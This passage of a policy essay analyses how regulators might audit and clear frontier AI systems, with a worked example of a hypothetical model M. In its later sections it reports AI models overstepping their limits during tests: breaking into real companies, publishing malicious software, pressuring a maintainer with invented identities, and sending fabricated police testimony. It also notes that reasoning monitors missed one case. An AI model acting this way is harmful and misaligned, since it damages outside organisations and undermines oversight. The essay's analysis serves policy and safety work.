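| The developer hires the auditor | Quick to arrange, with a cooperative developer | The developer pays | A few hundred specialists, plus security and accounting firms | Shopping, and the hope of repeat work |
| The developer hires a licensed verification organisation | The regulator can withdraw the licence | Fees, plus a licensing office | The same specialists, less those who do not qualify | The licence can make a lenient audit look official |
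| A government institute tests the system | No client to please, and access to secret intelligence | Tens of millions of dollars a year or more | Over 100 technical staff in Britain, fewer in the United States | Political pressure |
| Publicly funded research centres test it | No money from developers, and secure buildings | An extra step before the decision | Existing staff with security clearances | Dependence on the agency that funds them |
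| The regulator draws an auditor by lot and pays from a levy | The developer cannot choose or dismiss the auditor | A levy on developers | Several auditors for each speciality, which AI may lack | The draw may pick a weak auditor |

Licensing auditors does little by itself to remove financial conflicts of interest. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that verification organisations like those in the FRONTIER Act could become rubber stamps, because the companies they audit would pay them. Brundage and colleagues report that auditors competing for clients became rubber stamps in finance before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers or a regulator's pool could pay AI auditors instead, though they think the evidence is too thin to recommend one model. Insurers want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, but an insurer that covered only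 the first $1 billion of M's harm would have no stake in the other $99 billion.

A government institute has no client to please, but it answers to political leaders who can interfere with its decisions. Sexton cites the Fable 5 suspension as the kind of White House interference that a government gatekeeper would invite. Political leaders can also press an institute to pass a favoured company's model. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The public would lose $100 million if a regulator wrongly held back M once.

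The Federation of American Scientists favours research centres because their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. But the centres it names have Pentagon contracts. Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted earlier in 2026, might doubt that such a centre would judge it fairly.

Drawing auditors by lot has the best experimental support, and it directly addresses auditor shopping. The difficulty is finding enough auditors. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the experiment needed. By contrast, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for testers, began with eight member organisations with different specialities. Only one or two might be able to test M for biological risks, so the developer could guess which it would get. The regulator could draw the lead auditor by lot and let that auditor bring in specialists.

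The best choice for M is probably a combination of auditors who face different pressures. A developer can pressure the auditors it pays, while political pressure falls mainly on government testers. If an auditor drawn by lot and a government institute both report a clean result, no single source of pressure is likely to explain both. If three firms that all want the developer's next contract report clean results, that shared incentive could explain all three.

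### Rules for auditors who disagree with the developer

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no direct stake in the company they audit, and other members of the team to disclose any they hold. Anthropic also thinks its evaluators should hold no equity in it. Other professions treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. Those limits would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

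Waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors could exclude many of the experts, since many have recently worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such people could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. They would also bar auditors from selling consulting to the companies they assess.

Revoking a licence deters lenient auditors only if the regulator can catch them and is willing to lose them. Gujarat could always decertify auditors, but false reports were still routine. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts before the company collapsed, and Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. But Arthur Andersen collapsed too, leaving four large accounting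 firms. A regulator with only two firms able to test for biological risks would hesitate to ban one, so it also needs smaller penalties, such as fines or a year's exclusion from the draw.

An auditor who reports a danger also needs protection while the contract runs. The developer should owe the full fee whatever the auditor finds, and should need the regulator's consent to end the contract or cut off access. If the auditor leaves early, both sides should tell the regulator why. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft and put its objections on record. This is a reasonable safeguard because a dissenting auditor can be wrong.

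Disagreement within a team needs similar protection. Suppose four members think M is safe and the fifth, the only biologist, does not. The report should include the biologist's reasons, so that the lead auditor cannot reduce them to a cautious phrase in the summary.

Developers' employees also need protection, because they know where the problems are. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and auditors learn less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

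### The fight over what auditors may publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised that evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve a report's full text.

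The companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but six companies would have to divide eight evaluation organisations between them, so a regulator that wanted several audits of M might find none free.

More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Their worry about softened reports has some basis. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit the report's emphasis and tone, though they stood by its findings. Their fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents also affected what they wrote.

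On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the testing organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which staff they may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he agrees that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An auditor of M worries more about the developer choosing interviewees than about redaction, because the auditor knows when something has been redacted.

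Companies have good reasons to redact audit reports, but they can protect their secrets by controlling which facts are published, without any say over the auditor's conclusion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy cuts to METR's November report but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

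Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. For M, the regulator should announce each audit when it begins, so that the developer cannot hide a bad result. The published report should give the conclusion in the auditor's own words, along with the version tested, the access the auditor had, who paid for the audit and any conflicts of interest. It should also state what kinds of material the developer removed and whether the removals weakened the support for the conclusion.

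### An impartial auditor with the developer's tests

An auditor could meet all these conditions and still add almost nothing. Suppose M's developer runs its own tests, which miss 20% of dangerous systems, and would hide a bad result 5% of the time. If it reports a clean result, M's probability of harm falls from 5% to about 1.2%. An unpaid, perfectly honest auditor then runs the same tests on the same version and also gets a clean result. This shows that the developer did not lie, but it lowers the probability only to 1.0%, because the tests still miss the same 20% of dangerous systems. If the auditor had instead written unrelated tests that were just as good, the probability would have fallen to about 0.25%.

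Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says its outside teams apply their own methods. An auditor can also look for gaps in the developer's tests. Transluce will do this with OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges exposed false reports by measuring the same pollutants with the same equipment as the auditors. Repeating the measurements was enough because the equipment worked. M's regulator cannot assume that the developer's tests work, so it has to pay for different tests as well as honest testers.

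## Deciding to clear, to restrict or to ask for more

After four clean audits, the last of an unrelated kind, M's probability of harm is 0.098%, just under the threshold. Clearing M now would bring an expected benefit of almost $100 million and an expected loss of $98 million. The expected net gain to the public over holding M back is only about $2 million, so the regulator has little reason to hurry.

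### When another audit is worth the delay

Suppose a fifth audit is independent of the first four and misses 20% of dangerous systems. If M is dangerous, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting this in time to stop the release, so it reduces the expected loss by about $79 million. The audit is worth doing if the fee and the delay cost less than that.

Suppose the tests that would settle whether M is safe take six months, and the $100 million the public loses by waiting builds up evenly. Each month of delay costs about $17 million, so a month-long audit with a $1 million fee costs $18 million in total. Waiting for the fifth audit would leave the public about $61 million better off, on average, than clearing M at once. A sixth audit, also of a new kind, would again cost $18 million but would remove only about $16 million of the remaining $20 million. The regulator should therefore clear M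 after the fifth clean audit, at about 0.02%. The threshold alone is not enough to reach this decision, because it compares clearing M only with holding it back, and not with testing for another month.

The fifth audit would be worth slightly more than it cost even if it caught only one in five of the dangers that the others had missed, because it would remove about $20 million. Another audit of the same kind as the first three would remove only about $1.4 million. False alarms also reduce an audit's value. If the fifth audit raised a false alarm on 10% of safe systems, and each alarm kept M off the market for the other five months, the public would lose about $8 million more on average.

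An audit is worth nothing if the regulator would make the same ruling whatever the auditor found. Suppose M, the probability that the system is dangerous, is 0.01% before the audit, and an alarm is eight times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. An alarm would increase M to only 0.08%, and the regulator would still clear the system.

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) generalizes this calculation. The decision-maker can approve a policy, reject it or collect more evidence, and the "A-value" is the highest price at which more evidence is still worth buying. Calculating it takes only an estimate of the policy's effect and the estimate's standard error, with no starting probability like M's 5%. The method chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between what the decision-maker achieves and what someone who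 knew the truth would have achieved.

Across 42 studies of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each, the median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000. A few doubtful programmes therefore accounted for most of the value of further study. A follow-up costing $500,000 was worthwhile for only three of the 42.

The method suits M less well, because it leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, but a frontier system may be out of date within a year. Their advice to spend a limited budget first on the follow-up studies with the highest A-value per dollar is more useful here. A regulator with too few auditors might similarly send them to a system at 0.098%, where one audit is worth $79 million, before a system at 5% that needs several more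 audits to have any chance of passing.

### Releasing M with conditions

The regulator can also clear M for limited use. A restriction helps if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose that releasing M only to selected hospitals, banks and power companies would bring 30% of the benefit and 2% of the expected harm. With M at 0.098%, the limited release is worth about $28 million more than holding M back, compared with $2 million for a full release. The limited release would be justified even after a single clean audit, when M is at 1.0%, because it would bring $30 million in expected benefit and $21 million in expected harm. It would also reduce the benefit lost during the fifth audit, since the public would already have part of it.

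| Condition | Harm it can prevent or stop | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected users | Misuse by strangers | Misbehaviour by M itself; misuse by a selected user or a thief |
| Limits on functions, such as no internet access | Attacks that M carries out through that function | Dangerous advice that a person then follows |
| Live monitoring | Acts that the monitor recognises and blocks | Acts the monitor misjudges; anything a user has already learned |
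| Clearance that expires | Continuing harm, and reliance on old evidence | Everything that happens before the expiry date |

None of these conditions undoes harm. If M gives someone a recipe for a pathogen, the developer can close the account but cannot take back the recipe. Withdrawal is best at limiting harm that builds up slowly, such as a long series of small frauds.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure so that they could fix flaws in their software, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But limiting access to trustworthy users does not ensure that the model itself will behave safely. In July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, its successor, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented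 identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, though nobody had asked it to attack that project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, Kumari reports.

When a clearance expires, the developer has to bring new evidence or lose the permission. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model a similar process in *Regulation with Experimentation*, in which learning continues after approval and the regulator withdraws the product once enough bad news has accumulated. The absence of bad news is much weaker evidence. Suppose a dangerous M would cause its harm within the next three years, with every month equally likely. After six months without harm, M's probability of harm would fall only from 0.098% to 0.082%. A regulator should therefore base renewal on new tests and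 incident reports.

None of the four conditions can be enforced once a model's weights are published, because anyone with a copy can ignore them. Suppose that quickly withdrawing a hosted M would prevent half the harm, and that the stipulated $100 billion loss is the remaining half. With published weights, the loss would be $200 billion and the threshold would fall to 0.05%, so M at 0.098% would pass only if it were hosted.

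Releasing the weights can also weaken the evidence. If the fourth audit had tested M's filters, it would no longer count, because users could remove the filters. M would go back to 0.49%, and a clean fifth audit that did not depend on filters would lower it to 0.098%, which is still too high.

### How developers respond to the rule

Any rule for clearance affects which systems developers submit. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a drug company that knows its drug is bad but would profit from approval. The company will pay for a trial if its chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the profit, is greater than the trial's cost. A regulator can therefore deter such companies by keeping the chance that a bad drug passes below the trial's cost divided by the profit. Tetenov puts this ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last and largest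 kind before approval. The regulator doesn't need to know how many companies have bad drugs, since companies that know their drugs are bad will not apply.

Suppose clearance would be worth $1 billion to M's developer, even if M were dangerous, and four audits cost $4 million. The ratio of audit cost to clearance value is then 0.4%. A dangerous M has about a 1.9% chance of passing all four audits, so a developer that knew M was dangerous and did not care would expect to make $19 million after spending $4 million on fees. In Tetenov's model the regulator can only accept or reject, but a real regulator could also charge developers whose systems fail. A charge of $16 million would make applying unprofitable for that developer and would hardly deter one that believed M was safe.

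This reasoning protects the regulator only from developers that know their system is bad. An honest developer could easily be wrong about M. Audits that together missed 15% of dangerous systems would leave M at 0.8%, eight times the threshold. So the regulator needs both the threshold and a rule that makes bluffing unprofitable.

Tetenov justifies the worst-case approach in an earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), by noting that the supply of bad ideas may be almost unlimited. Training frontier models from scratch is too expensive to create such a supply, but a developer can cheaply make slightly different versions of one model. If each dangerous version had a 1.9% chance of passing, independently of the others, 37 versions would give the developer about an even chance of getting at least one through.

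Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that how far a regulator should tighten its standard for repeated attempts depends on how the cost of research changes with the number of things tested. If the cost is fixed, the standard should tighten in line with the number of tests. If the cost rises in proportion to that number, no correction is necessary. M's regulator could therefore require a full set of audits for every version, so that the cost rises with the number of versions. It should also treat each version's failure as evidence about the next, because closely related versions probably share the same danger.

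Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model when an applicant stops testing. The applicant pays for the research, gains from approval whether or not the product is good, and cannot hide results. If the applicant decides when to apply and the regulator can only approve or reject, the applicant stops at the point where the regulator is indifferent between the two. For M that point is 0.1%. The developer would buy audits until M just passed, and the expected harm would cancel almost all of the expected benefit to the public, as it does at 0.098%.

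A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence sets a higher bar, because it doesn't pay for that evidence. The developer expects this and gives up sooner on a system that has had some bad results. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower bar than it would otherwise set. M's regulator could announce that it will clear a system at 0.02%, and then keep its word.

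They also find that when research is expensive or delay is costly, society can do better by letting the applicant decide when to stop. This result fits M poorly because their measure of social welfare adds the applicant's profit to the regulator's gains and losses, and because a mistake in M's case would do far more harm than the research would cost.

Letting a developer keep testing until it gets a clean result poses a limited risk, provided the regulator sees every result. To bring M from 5% to 0.1%, the results together must be 53 times as probable for a safe system as for a dangerous one. A dangerous system has at most a 1.9% chance (1 in 53) of reaching that point by luck, however many audits its developer buys. The 1.9% limit does not hold if the regulator underestimates how often its auditors miss the same danger.

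*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) models an applicant who can quit at any time. The regulator's best rule is to start with a fixed approval standard and lower it only when the evidence is so discouraging that the applicant would otherwise quit. The standard never goes back up, and if the evidence falls below a certain level, the regulator lets the applicant quit. Products approved later are therefore more likely to be bad. McClellan sees something similar in drug regulation, where the FDA proposed an easier standard for Alzheimer's drugs in 2018 after years of failed trials.

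The best approval rule is different when the applicant knows more than the regulator. A confident applicant may choose a fast track, where the bar starts low and rises if early results are poor. An applicant that privately doubts its product finds this less attractive because it expects to face the higher bar. McClellan also shows that expensive testing can help the regulator, since an applicant that has to pay for the tests is less tempted to overstate its confidence.

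Lowering the bar makes sense when a drug company might abandon a promising treatment because another trial costs $100 million. It makes much less sense for M, whose developer has already paid to train it and would be unlikely to abandon it over a $1 million audit. If M's regulator lowered its bar at all, it could go from 0.02% to 0.1% at most. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that a lower bar can even make an applicant less likely to pass if the cost of evidence rises faster than the expected revenue.

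The fast track is easier to adapt. A developer confident in M could agree that one confirmed alarm would double the number of audits it needed, in exchange for earlier access to selected users.

### When the review is late

If a review runs past its deadline, the law can clear the system by default, as OpenAI's blueprint would, or hold it. Suppose the deadlines for 200 systems like M pass before any audit has finished. On average, ten of them are dangerous. Clearing all 200 by default would cause $1 trillion in expected harm, whereas holding them until tests showed which were dangerous would cost the public $19 billion.

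Clearing by default also rewards a developer for handing over documents late or submitting M just before a holiday. Khan adds that methods for measuring several of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint do not exist yet and will take years to build. The regulator would therefore miss the most deadlines in its first years, and clearing by default would let through the largest number of unexamined systems then.

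Holding systems by default would make it easier for officials to stall. The law could reduce this risk by pausing the review clock only while the regulator is waiting on the developer, and by sending overdue cases to a judge who can order a decision. Sexton also wants every decision to block or release a system to have a time limit and, as far as possible, to be reversible.

The limited release would be a better default for a hosted M. On the earlier assumptions, M could go to selected users if the deadline passed after at least one clean audit. Before any audit, the same release would bring $100 million in expected harm for less than $30 million in benefit, so M should not be released yet.

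### What a gate at release misses

A decision about whether to release a system cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, during testing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. In August it found a fourth case that the first search had missed. According to its September analysis, it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

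All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached its database | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and went on |
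| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software; 15 systems ran it, and it used one company's stolen credentials | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation and went on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had studied this case less closely |

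A regulator's veto on release would have come too late for the organisations that these models attacked, because the harm came from the kind of test that a gate requires, with the usual safeguards off. So the regulator has to count the risk of the audit itself. Suppose a dangerous M had one chance in 1,000 of causing its $100 billion harm during an audit. The first audit, with a 5% chance that M is dangerous, would carry an expected loss of $5 million. By the fifth, that chance would be about 0.1% and the expected loss about $100,000. Strict isolation matters most at the start, and it costs very little compared with $5 million.

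Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Clean results on its older tests were therefore poor evidence about this behaviour, however often the tests were repeated.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring evidence that let them continue. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most replays. A regulator that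 ruled in August on the company's first account would probably have asked only for better network settings.

Live monitoring would have helped. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Even an alarm the next day would have been too late, since the malicious package was public for only about an hour.

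Internal use is harder for a regulator to see. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support it. In October, Anthropic disclosed minor incidents from tests and internal use, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented witness testimony about an unsolved murder to a police tip line, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

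The White House accord covers training, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that its signatories agreed to make sure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. But the accord is voluntary. A regulator with authority over M before release could require the developer to isolate test machines, report break-ins within days and give notice before using M in its own research. It could also place inspectors inside the company, like the METR team already working at Anthropic.

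A clearance can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, and the next update could reverse the improvement. The regulator could require a short, fixed set of tests for every update to M, and a full audit if the results moved by more than an agreed amount or M gained a new tool.

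### Checking whether the bar was right

Disasters are too rare to show a regulator whether it requires enough evidence. If each cleared system had a true risk of 1%, ten times the threshold, the regulator could clear 100 systems and still have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster. Smaller failures are more informative because they are more common. Suppose auditors found 40 serious problems in a group of systems before release, and users and researchers found ten more in the following year. The auditors missed at least 20% of the problems, and probably more, since some will still be undiscovered.

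The regulator should also draw a random sample of cleared systems each year and have new auditors examine them with newer methods. If five clean audits reduced the probability that a system like M is dangerous to 0.02%, the auditors would have only about a 1% chance of finding a dangerous system among 50. Finding one would be strong evidence that the earlier audits overlapped more, or missed more, than the regulator had assumed. The regulator should decide what it will do about such a finding before it draws the sample. Searching the developer's own records would be less reliable, as Anthropic's first search showed.

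Holding back safe systems can easily look like a sign that the regulator's bar is too high, even when it isn't. If the regulator held back 1,000 systems, each with a 0.2% probability of harm, 998 would be safe, and their developers could complain of needless delays. But the two dangerous ones would have done $200 billion in harm if cleared, twice what the delays cost. The regulator would have reason to lower its bar if new tests showed that such systems were dangerous much less often than estimated, or if delays were costing the public much more than $100 million each.
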